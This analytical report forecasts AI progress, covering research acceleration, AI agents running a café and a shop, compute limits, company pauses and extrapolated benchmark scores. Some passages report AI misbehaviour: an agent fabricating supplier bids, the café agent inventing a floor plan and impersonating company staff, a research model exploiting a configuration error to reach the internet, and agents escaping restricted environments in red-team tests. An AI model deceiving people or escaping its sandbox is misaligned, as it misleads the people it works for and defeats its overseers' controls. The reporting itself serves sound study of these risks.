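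Faster coding also leaves people with more code to check. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic's staff said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 typically made them twice as productive. For Mythos, their average estimate was four times. Todd is sceptical of these figures because a METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain from Mythos at about 1.6 times.

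When researchers become more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold rise in productivity would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relationship held for larger gains, researchers would have to become six times as productive to double the rate of progress. According to Todd, Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold rise would not double it.

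METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate doesn't firmly establish a doubling either, because its margin of error is wide. It also doesn't separate the effect of AI's help with research from that of other causes, such as larger training runs.

The trend in how much AI tools raise productivity matters more than the current level. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that these tools now make programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. If the trend continued, they would be 20 times as productive in 2028, which the group's model suggests would be enough to noticeably speed up AI progress. But this tenfold rise in two years is extrapolated from surveys, which are weak evidence for so large a change because respondents tend to overestimate the benefit.

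### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up its own development without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

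The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this return at 1. The effect of algorithms on AI is the 6.5 from the ECI formula above. The remaining quantity, the effect of AI on research, must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

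Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives 0.59, so a gain of one point leads to another 0.59 points, then 0.34, then 0.20, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. This simple calculation ignores how long each round takes, but it shows that feedback can more than double the eventual benefit of an improvement and still die out. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point, and the process would keep going.

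The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and this table calculates the threshold for each, assuming that research effort still triples every year:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, for the largest models | 18% |
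| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would already be above the threshold. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold as a result, the return to research is lower and every threshold in the table should be higher. The 9% is also based on the kind of self-reports that METR found unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and they believe AI's effect on research has been increasing. The feedback probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but it could become so within a few years.

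In the same model, AI research could also cause a temporary jump. Suppose that training an AI system involves two procedures, each using half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. After that, improving the same procedure further barely helps, and progress slows until AI can improve the other one.

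Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and consider it likely, because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of the work than others. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. To people outside the company, a spurt could look the same as a jump from a larger base model.

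### Is computing power the real limit?

The main reason to doubt a large acceleration is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, and the rest went to experiments and other training. If a company automated all of its researchers tomorrow, it would have to test far more ideas on the same number of chips.

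Wiblin interprets Anthropic's report on Mythos to mean that the company considers computing power a much more important input than staff. He also notes that its research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. An AI researcher told him that some year-long projects from his PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet progress in the field stayed roughly constant because the remaining problems had become harder.

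These examples show that more labour alone may not help much, but better labour still might. A researcher with exceptional judgement can learn more from ten experiments than an ordinary one learns from a hundred. AI might also find ways to run useful tests on smaller models or use existing chips more efficiently. 80,000 Hours describes AI agents that read the entire research literature and test thousands of ideas in small experiments, and thinks the resulting feedback could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

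So the most important question is how well good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate this from AI companies' spending was inconclusive. Wiblin thinks fully automating Anthropic's staff might only double the rate of progress, or might increase it tenfold or twentyfold. So even if the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26% to 100%, that might not settle the question.

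### Which causes are most likely to repeat?

A larger base model is the best-supported candidate for causing another jump before 2029. The relationship between training compute and capability has held for years, and companies are already building the data centres they need. Better scaffolds have the next strongest evidence, because they can produce large gains on ARC-AGI-3 with the same model, although they may help less with ordinary paid work.

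More inference compute ranks third. There is clearly room for a gain on software tasks, but companies can make that gain only once, and many customers won't want to pay as much for an AI as for a person. The use of AI in AI research ranks fourth. It is growing quickly, and some further acceleration seems likely, but the evidence that the acceleration would sustain itself is weak.

A new training method ranks last in strength of evidence. Reasoning training had a larger measured effect on the public trend than any other recent advance, but it is a single example, and continual learning hasn't yet produced comparable results. The two lowest-ranked causes are also the most likely to change the pace of progress for years, so a forecast based only on the best-supported causes would leave out much of the chance of a very early date.

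## Which work may stay out of reach, and what could slow progress?

Even if AI keeps improving quickly, agents may still be unable to do many jobs. Agents improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, and most jobs include work that no computer can check. Progress could also slow on all tasks if companies run short of chips or decide to pause.

### Why checkable work comes first

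Training on verifiable rewards requires a huge number of attempts and a quick way to check each one. Programming offers both, because a company can have a model try to fix the same bug a thousand times in parallel and run the tests after each attempt. Wiblin says that METR and many others have observed that the amount of feedback available seems to be the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. AI companies have also worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because better coding agents help build the next model.

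A chief executive gets much less feedback. Part of the job is deciding which problems deserve attention, and the effects of a decision may take months to appear. Even then, it is hard to know whether another choice would have been better. If a café drops its pastries in June and sales fall in July, the cause could be the menu, the weather or the holidays. Researchers often call this kind of work "messy" or "fuzzy".

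Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves agents' performance on messy work. Some carry-over seems likely, because an agent that learns to split a programming project into parts, check each part and abandon a failing approach could plan an event the same way. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) offers some support for this. Many of its projects are design work that a program can't grade, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. But AI companies don't disclose how much they train their models directly on design work, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from carry-over.

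Skills learned on checkable tasks could also carry over only weakly to other work. When developers train a model on these tasks, they have already chosen the problem and defined success, so the model gets little practice at deciding what is worth doing. If that is the main ability agents lack, they could become superhuman programmers but remain mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin considers this one of the four biggest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it decades later.

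A company could test whether training on code helps a model with messy work by giving one copy of the model extra training on code alone, then comparing it with the original on messy tasks. Wiblin suspects that AI companies have learned something about this from their own experiments, but he knows of no published results.

### Can agents run a business?

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, built a simulation of a vending machine company. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that an agent runs the company for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

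Agents start with $500. Wiblin reports that the best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

That rather odd strategy involves talking suppliers into handing over stock almost for free and selling only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Models rarely stop to look for an approach like this. Some recent models also do worse because their developers have trained them to avoid cutthroat tactics, so a low score can be a sign of honesty. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in August while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It was competing against other agents, so its score may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

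The AI Village gives models projects in the real world. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. Earlier models often forgot what they were doing, and people had to step in. Newer models stay on track better but spend too much time planning.

Andon Labs' most realistic tests are a café in Stockholm, with an agent named Mona, and a shop in San Francisco, with an agent named Luna. Mona hired two baristas, found electricity and broadband suppliers, and applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. But it made up the floor plan for that application and twice impersonated Andon Labs employees while trying to get an alcohol licence. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks, when Mona ordered 120 eggs though the café had no stove.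 After fresh tomatoes spoiled, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

In its first two months, a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona sold $10,378 of food and drink, or about $170 a day, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). On many days, Mona's AI costs matched or exceeded the revenue. Ten sales would have to average $17 each to bring in $170, so business has probably shrunk. Some of the first customers may have come out of curiosity.

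Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food seems to have done a lot of damage. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), Mona stopped after pastries went unsold during the summer. In November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. The café's accounts would show the cost of every wasted pastry, but not what those customers would have spent. The display case was still empty after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

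Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop, had a budget of $100,000, and the shop's rent was $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna chose the stock, interviewed about 20 people and opened the shop on 1 April. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left, while the AI had cost about $20,000 to run. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

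The true loss is probably larger than the fall in Luna's budget. By these figures, the shop had spent about $60,000 ($100,000 + $20,000 − $60,000). Five months' rent and the AI costs add up to $57,500, which would leave only $2,500 for wages and stock, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills separately.

Luna also needed help with management. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look for its own rules. The company also stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law.

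Neither business can be compared with a similar one run by people, and Wiblin notes that most new cafés opened by people also fail within a few years. So the losses alone don't show that Mona is worse than a typical new owner. The individual mistakes are stronger evidence, since few owners would respond to waste by no longer offering food.

Agents also struggle with long office projects. In mid-2026, Fable 5 met every requirement on only about 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks. Claude Opus 5 overtook it that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5.2's later score counts individual criteria, so it doesn't show how many whole tasks it completed.

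### A lasting gap or a shrinking one?

These failures could persist. Mona and Luna were reasonably good at daily chores, such as filling in forms and arranging shifts. They were worst at strategy, which Wiblin says Luna barely thought about. A manager also relies on many facts that no model could have learned in training, such as which supplier is often late and what regular customers ask for. An agent has to keep these in its notes and remember to check them. If agents fail because current training doesn't teach them to set goals or learn from experience, making them better programmers may not help much.

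On the other hand, agents looked just as hopeless at freelance work in October 2025. The best agent now passes two in five of those projects, though the earlier corrupted files and misshapen buildings could easily have looked like signs of a basic limitation. Wiblin sees improvement in messy work too, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

The optimists have a better record so far, since agents have overcome many supposed barriers. But the rapid rise in RLI scores only partly supports their view. RLI projects come with a complete brief, so the scores don't show that agents are getting better at working without one.

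### Why can't we tell whether the gap is closing?

To know whether agents are catching up on messy tasks, we would need to compare how fast they are improving at messy and clean ones. Current tests don't allow this because their scores have different units. Vending-Bench 2 measures dollars, METR's tests measure minutes of human work, and the RLI measures finished projects. We have no obvious way to tell whether a tenfold rise in money on Vending-Bench 2 is a bigger improvement than a rise from 10% to 75% on hard programming tasks.

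Results from one test can support very different forecasts. If agents' final balance on Vending-Bench 2 keeps rising by $9,000 a year, as it did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, it will take about six more years to reach $63,000. If it keeps growing tenfold each year, it will take less than ten months.

Converting pass rates to log-odds would help only a little in comparing progress across tests, because the same gain in capability would still move some tests' scores much more than others. Scores on a messy test could rise more slowly because its tasks vary more in difficulty, rather than because agents are learning more slowly.

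Another problem with the real-world experiments is that too much changes at once. The AI Village has changed its projects, models and technical setup over time. The café has also changed models, and the season has gone from summer to winter.

A better experiment would use two versions of the same jobs. In the clean version, an agent would get a complete brief and a way to check its work. In the messy version, it would have to get missing details from a client who sometimes changes their mind. Researchers could time people on both versions and then test several generations of models. If agents' time horizons doubled faster on the clean version, the gap between clean and messy work would be widening. This experiment would be expensive and would still leave out jobs whose results take months to appear.

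### Why the last 10% of a job matters so much

Suppose a designer spends 36 hours on the drawings, prices and orders for each new kitchen, and 4 hours visiting the house and talking to the client. If an agent learns to do the 36 hours of work instantly, the designer can finish ten kitchens in 40 hours instead of one. However much better the agent gets at those tasks, the designer can't finish more than ten in that time, and the firm still needs a designer.

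One person can produce at most 1 / (1 − share of hours covered) times as much as before. The table applies this to the kitchen designer. In the last column, the designer also has to check the agent's work, which takes a tenth as long as doing it.

| Share of hours covered | Kitchens per 40 hours, no checking | Kitchens per 40 hours, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
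| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit from the designer | 10 |

If nobody checks the agent's work, covering the first half of the job only doubles output. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, and covering the final 1% removes the limit. If people do check the work, output never rises above ten kitchens, even when the agent can do the whole job. The largest gains therefore come only when an agent can do the whole job reliably enough for people to stop checking its work.

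A task that an agent doesn't cover can also matter much more than the time it takes would suggest. Mona did most of a café manager's work, so its coverage might look high if we counted hours. But deciding whether to keep selling food takes only a few minutes, and a bad decision can lose a café much of its business.

AI research has the same kind of limit. Wiblin thinks important parts of it besides coding could easily lag many years behind.

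### Chips, memory and power

A shortage of chips would slow progress on clean and messy work alike. The world's supply of AI computing power is tripling every year, but Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print the chips is growing by only 20% a year. Computing power can grow faster than the number of machines partly because AI companies are taking over production that would otherwise go to phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. They can't keep doing this once they use most of the supply. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which training compute would have to grow more slowly.

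We can roughly estimate the effect of slower compute growth with the formula that relates effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose growth in training compute fell from fourfold a year to 1.5-fold while algorithms kept improving threefold. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold. That would add about 10 ECI points a year (6.5 × ln 4.5) instead of 16.

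Progress would slow by about 40% in this example. The slowdown would be worse if researchers also had too few chips to test new algorithms. But 80,000 Hours expects training compute to keep growing quickly until 2028, so a chip shortage is more likely to delay milestones in the 2030s than to prevent a near-term surprise.

Electricity might run short, but it is hard to say when. A recent AI chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so three million chips would need about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. How soon companies can get that much power depends heavily on local grids and building permits.

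### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, and both pauses are over. The first lasted two weeks and followed the discovery of security risks in Astra, OpenAI's next model, as Miranda reports in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026).

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

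OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope or telling users what it had done. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

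These interruptions were too short to change timelines much. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have fallen behind by only about 1 ECI point at the recent rate of 14 a year, which is well within the margin of error for a single model's score. The cancelled release made customers wait a few weeks longer for an upgrade.

Future pauses could be longer. More capable agents will probably be better at escaping restricted environments, so making training safe could take more work each time. If such problems stopped training for three months of every year, a company might lose up to a quarter of its annual progress.

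### Could companies agree to slow down?

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is the main argument for slowing down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have called on AI companies to slow development. Donald Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg didn't accept the idea, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

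More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of AI development. Some of these tools would have to be technical, because companies and governments won't trust an agreement unless they can check that nobody is secretly training a larger model. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want to be able to coordinate a pause if future evidence shows it is necessary, though wanting this doesn't commit any of them to pausing.

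The companies also have strong financial reasons to keep going. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors are unlikely to welcome slower progress on either company's main product.

A coordinated slowdown could still delay AI milestones far more than OpenAI's pauses did, since an agreement could last for years and cover every leading company. The likelihood of such an agreement depends on politics, so past benchmark scores are almost no help in estimating it. Anyone who forecasts AGI by extending those scores is assuming that no agreement comes first.

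## How fast must agents improve to cover most work?

The Center for AI Safety has written that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, Welingelichte Kringen reports. Claude Fable 5.2 now passes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). To show how much more progress may be needed, we extend the RLI scores to estimate when the best agent would pass 90%, assuming that no agreement to slow down and no chip shortage interrupts progress. The dates that follow are our own calculations and only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the scores follow a simple curve.

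### Four routes from 41% to 90%

The best score was 2.5% at the end of October 2025 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026. The second score came a day after Fable 5.2's release, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. The two scores are therefore about 12.3 months apart. This table fits the four curves from the earlier test to them and extends each one:

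| What stays constant | Passes 51% | Passes 90% | Passes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score doubles every 3 months | December 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| Log-odds rise by 0.27 a month | December 2026 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| Score rises by 3.1 points a month | February 2027 | February 2028 | May 2028 |
| 4% of remaining failures disappear each month | March 2027 | June 2030 | February 2035 |

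In the second row, the log-odds of success rose from −3.66 to −0.35, a gain of 3.31, or 0.27 a month. A 90% success rate has log-odds of +2.20, so the agents need to gain another 2.55, which would take 9.5 months at the same rate.

If "most work" means just over half of these projects, all four curves reach that share by March 2027, so the choice of curve hardly matters. The curves' dates span more than three years for 90% of projects and almost eight years for 99%.

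The doubling curve can't continue for long, because another 1.3 doublings would take the score to 100% in early March 2027, and scores can't go higher. Welingelichte Kringen makes the same objection. Progress must fall below the curve before the score reaches 100%, so February 2027 is better treated as a very early date than as a central estimate.

The straight line in percentage points has the same flaw, but reaches 100% later. It also fitted the earlier scores badly. That leaves the log-odds line and the proportional fall in failures. Both slow down as they approach 100%, but their dates for agents passing 90% are almost three years apart.

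### How quickly can the remaining failures disappear?

Extending the log-odds line means assuming that the best agent's failure rate will eventually halve faster than it ever has on the RLI. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the share of projects it failed fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, an average rate that would halve failures every 17 months. From July to November, failures fell fast enough to halve every eight months. For the log-odds line to hold, they would have to halve about every three months by the time agents complete 90% of projects.

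The slow fall in failures so far isn't strong evidence against the log-odds line, though. When an agent fails nearly everything, even a large improvement removes only a small share of its failures. Going from a 2.5% success rate to 5% doubles the number of finished projects but cuts failures by less than 3%. A curve fitted to failures when success rates are this low will probably be too pessimistic.

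The MIT study of written tasks gives a rate of improvement for the middle of the scale, where agents on the RLI are now. In the July 2026 version, Mertens and colleagues estimate that failure rates halve every 2.19 to 2.76 years, depending on the length of the task. Cutting the best agent's failure rate on the RLI from 58.7% to 10% would take log₂(58.7/10) = 2.55 halvings. At those rates, it would pass 90% of projects between mid-2032 and late 2033. The slower rates in the study's first version, published in April, would move that to about 2033 to 2035.

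Those rates are for minimally sufficient work. The RLI's standard is closer to the study's "average worker" standard. By that standard, failures halve every 2.3 to 3.1 years, so the success rate would reach 90% between late 2032 and late 2034.

There are two reasons to think these dates are too late for the RLI. First, the MIT rate comes from other tasks and from models released before September 2025. In log-odds, the best RLI score has risen about nine times as fast as success rates in the MIT study (0.27 a month, compared with 0.03). Second, halving times aren't constant. In a footnote to the April version, Mertens and colleagues say their halving times apply only around the middle of their data and "are not stable over time". They assume that the log-odds of success rise in a straight line, which means halving times get shorter as failures become rare.

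Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete 88% to 97% of their own tasks by 2030, because success rates on those tasks start higher. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. They also warn that curves that match at middling success rates can give very different dates for rates near 100%. The RLI projections have the same problem, which is worse for 99% than for 90%.

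A score of 99% may not be possible on the RLI, since that would allow only two failures in 240 projects. If evaluators wrongly rejected 2% of acceptable deliverables, a perfect agent would fail about five projects and score 98%. A forecast of when agents will reach 99% therefore depends partly on how consistent the evaluators will be.

### What pace would be fast enough?

We can also calculate the pace needed to meet a given deadline. The table gives the monthly gain in log-odds required from November 2026, with its size relative to the observed gain of 0.27 in brackets.

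| Deadline | To pass 90% | To pass 99% |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.19 (69%) | 0.36 (135%) |
| End of 2028 | 0.10 (37%) | 0.19 (72%) |
| End of 2030 | 0.05 (19%) | 0.10 (37%) |

Only one of the six targets requires faster progress than in the past year. To pass 90% by the end of 2028, agents need to improve just over a third as fast as they have been. Even the 40% slowdown in the earlier chip-shortage example would leave a pace of 0.16 a month, enough to reach 90% around March 2028.

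At the MIT study's rate of 0.03 a month, however, agents would miss every target in the table. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether progress on the remaining projects is closer to the past year's rate on the RLI or to the MIT study's rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of 0.15 and 0.18 log-odds a month. If they continued at the same rates, agents would complete 90% of the tasks in each group by about February 2028.

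At OpenAI's pace, the RLI score would pass 90% between January and April 2028. That pace comes from internal estimates by a company that sells agents, and the estimates cover only AI research. But they are some evidence that agents are improving several times faster than in the MIT study, and not only on the RLI.

### Was the past year unusually fast?

All of the RLI's results come from a period when progress may have been faster than usual. The first were recorded in October 2025, which is also when METR thinks progress at Anthropic sped up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's report, Rodriguez says METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

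Doubling the RLI's 0.27 a month because of METR's finding would therefore count the same acceleration twice. The finding is more useful for estimating what would happen if the acceleration ended. If Anthropic's models went back to half their recent pace, the RLI score would reach 90% in June 2028 instead of August 2027. Across METR's whole range, the date would fall between November 2027 and March 2029. This assumes that growth in RLI scores speeds up and slows down in proportion to growth in capability.

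A return to the old pace seems less likely if METR is right about the cause. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. That use would probably increase as the models improve. But Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure.

Further acceleration would move the 90% date less than the 99% date, because it would have less time to build up. Suppose the monthly gain starts at 0.27 and grows smoothly, doubling every year. Agents would then pass 90% in late June 2027, only two months earlier than on the straight log-odds line, and 99% in November 2027, six months earlier than on that line.

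### What do jumps do to the forecast?

The curves are all based on the assumption that agents improve a little every month, but the RLI record has risen unevenly. In log-odds, Opus 4.8 added 0.74 to Opus 4.6's score, and Fable 5 added another 0.73. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 together raised the record by only 0.36. Then Fable 5.2 alone added 0.96.

A single release can therefore shift a projection a lot. If the log-odds line ended at Opus 5.5's 21.3% instead, it would reach 90% in May 2028, nine months later than the current projection. A forecaster who updates the line after every release will keep making large changes, even if the underlying pace stays the same.

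To see how jumps affect the date, suppose all progress comes from jumps of 1.2 log-odds that arrive at random, once every 4.5 months on average. A jump is equally likely on any day, however long it has been since the last one. The average pace is 1.2/4.5, or 0.27 log-odds a month, the same as before.

Two jumps would take the score from 41.3% to 88.6%, just short of the target, so agents would need a third, which would take it to 96%. The median time to make three jumps is 12 months, and in 80% of cases it takes between 5 and 24 months. Steady progress would take 9.5 months every time.

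In this model, agents have a 15% chance of passing 90% within six months, which could not happen with steady progress. They also have a 41% chance of still being below 90% at the end of 2027, though steady progress would have taken them past it that August. They have a 92% chance of passing 90% by the end of 2028.

The median is later than 9.5 months here mostly because two jumps fall just short. This table changes the size of the jumps while keeping the average pace the same:

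| Size of each jump | Average gap | Jumps needed | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | None | None | 9.5 months | None |
| 0.30 | 1.1 months | 9 | 10 months | 6 to 15 months |
| 0.96 | 3.6 months | 3 | 10 months | 4 to 19 months |
| 1.20 | 4.5 months | 3 | 12 months | 5 to 24 months |
| 1.30 | 4.9 months | 2 | 8 months | 3 to 19 months |

Jumps of 1.3 give an earlier median than jumps of 1.2 because two jumps of 1.3 are just enough to pass 90%. This result depends on where the target happens to lie, so we shouldn't generalize from it. The mean wait is never shorter than with steady progress. For jumps of 1.2, it is 13.5 months, or three gaps of 4.5 months.

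The wide range is the more reliable result. Evidence that AI progress is jumpy should make forecasters less certain of the date in both directions. They should expect 90% sooner only if the jumps add to the progress already in the trend. If jumps of 1.2 came twice as often, the average pace would double and the median would fall from 12 months to 6.

Real jumps are probably less random than the jumps in the model. Companies need time to gather chips for a larger base model, so a second big jump right after the first is less likely than in the model, and so is a two-year gap. More regular gaps would narrow the range. The jumps in the main example are also slightly larger than any step between record-holders so far, which makes the range wider than past steps alone would justify.

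### How much could the scores themselves mislead?

Scale Labs publishes the automation rate without a confidence interval, but the sample is small enough for luck to affect the result. The margin of error for October 2025 runs from 1% to 5%. The log-odds line reaches 90% in late June 2027 if the true rate was 1%, and in mid-November if it was 5%. The margin of error on Fable 5.2's score gives a similar range of dates, from early July to late October.

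The trend also looks too steep because the July 2026 setup was stronger. By then the Center for AI Safety had raised even the basic spending limit from $30 to $50 a project. If the first agents would have scored 5% in the new setup, agents have since improved by 0.21 log-odds a month, which again gives mid-November 2027 as the date for reaching 90%.

The projects that agents still fail could also be much harder than the ones they pass, a difference that a single average can hide. According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents struggle most when many files have to fit together, as in a construction drawing.

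Suppose half of the projects are easy, with a success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 2.5%. The average is 41.25%, the same as Fable 5.2's score. If each half has been gaining 0.35 log-odds a month, the average would also have been about 2.5% in October 2025, so this version fits both published scores as well as the single line does. But it reaches 90% in January 2028, five months later than the single line, because the easy half soon has almost no failures left and further gains must come from the hard half.

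Agents can be much better at some kinds of work than others. On OpenAI's research tasks, its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% of the time at launching them, and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The gap between monitoring runs and writing that code is 2.4 log-odds. If agents improved at writing the code at the pace of OpenAI's overall figures, they would need 13 to 16 months to get as good at it as they already are at monitoring.

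These corrections mostly point to a later date. Some evidence suggests a still faster pace, but that would bring the 90% date forward by only a couple of months unless the acceleration were very sharp. August 2027 therefore looks somewhat early as a central estimate for reaching 90% on the RLI, and late 2027 to mid-2028 seems more reasonable. A large jump could still bring the date forward to the first half of 2027.

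### What about work outside the index?

Even a score of 90% would cover only the kinds of freelance projects in the RLI. We would need a separate starting point for other work, and some of that work doesn't have one. For example, no model in Hong's November test met Epoch AI's standard, and we can't extrapolate from a success rate of zero because its log-odds are undefined.

The 65% that the best models earned in October doesn't solve this problem, because Hong and colleagues gave credit for completing parts of each task. With only 11 tasks, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 57% chance of failing them all (0.95¹¹ = 0.57), and one that succeeded 1% of the time would have a 90% chance.

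If agents improved at this work as fast as they have on the RLI, they would reach 90% by June 2028 starting from 5%, or by December 2028 starting from 1%. At half that pace, they would reach 90% by January 2030 or January 2031, respectively. Epoch would have to test agents on hundreds of tasks, instead of 11, to tell whether they start at 5% or 1%.

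## How quickly does ability turn into use?

Even if agents can pass 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) by 2028, clients will still have to decide whether to use them. Over the past year, the share of US firms that use AI has risen much more slowly than agents' scores. But AI companies' revenue has risen sharply, so some customers respond to better agents within months.

### When is an agent worth using?

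Suppose a firm pays freelancers $200 for each product video, and an agent can make an acceptable one 41.3% of the time, like the best agent on the RLI. The firm could let the agent try first and hire a freelancer only when it fails. This saves money if:

cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < chance of success × freelancer's price

The right-hand side is 0.413 × $200, or about $83. At July's best score of 15.8%, it was about $32. If an attempt and a check cost $50 together, using the agent would have lost the firm money in July and saved it money in November. A firm whose checks raised the total above $83 would still have no reason to switch.

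This assumes that the firm catches every bad video. Suppose one bad video in ten reaches a customer and costs the firm $2,000. On an average job, the firm would then pay $106 for freelancers to replace the failures it caught (0.9 × 0.587 × $200) and lose $117 to the ones it missed (0.1 × 0.587 × $2,000). The total would be $223, so hiring a freelancer every time for $200 would be cheaper even if the agent were free. Liability therefore matters most in fields such as medicine, where one missed mistake can cost far more than the work.

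The firm also has to connect the agent to its files and accounts and decide what the agent may do without permission. Then the firm may have to reorganize the work so that the people who check the agent's output can keep up.

Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US training programme for small-business owners in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that chatbots were far more common than agents, which only 18% used.

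### How many firms use AI?

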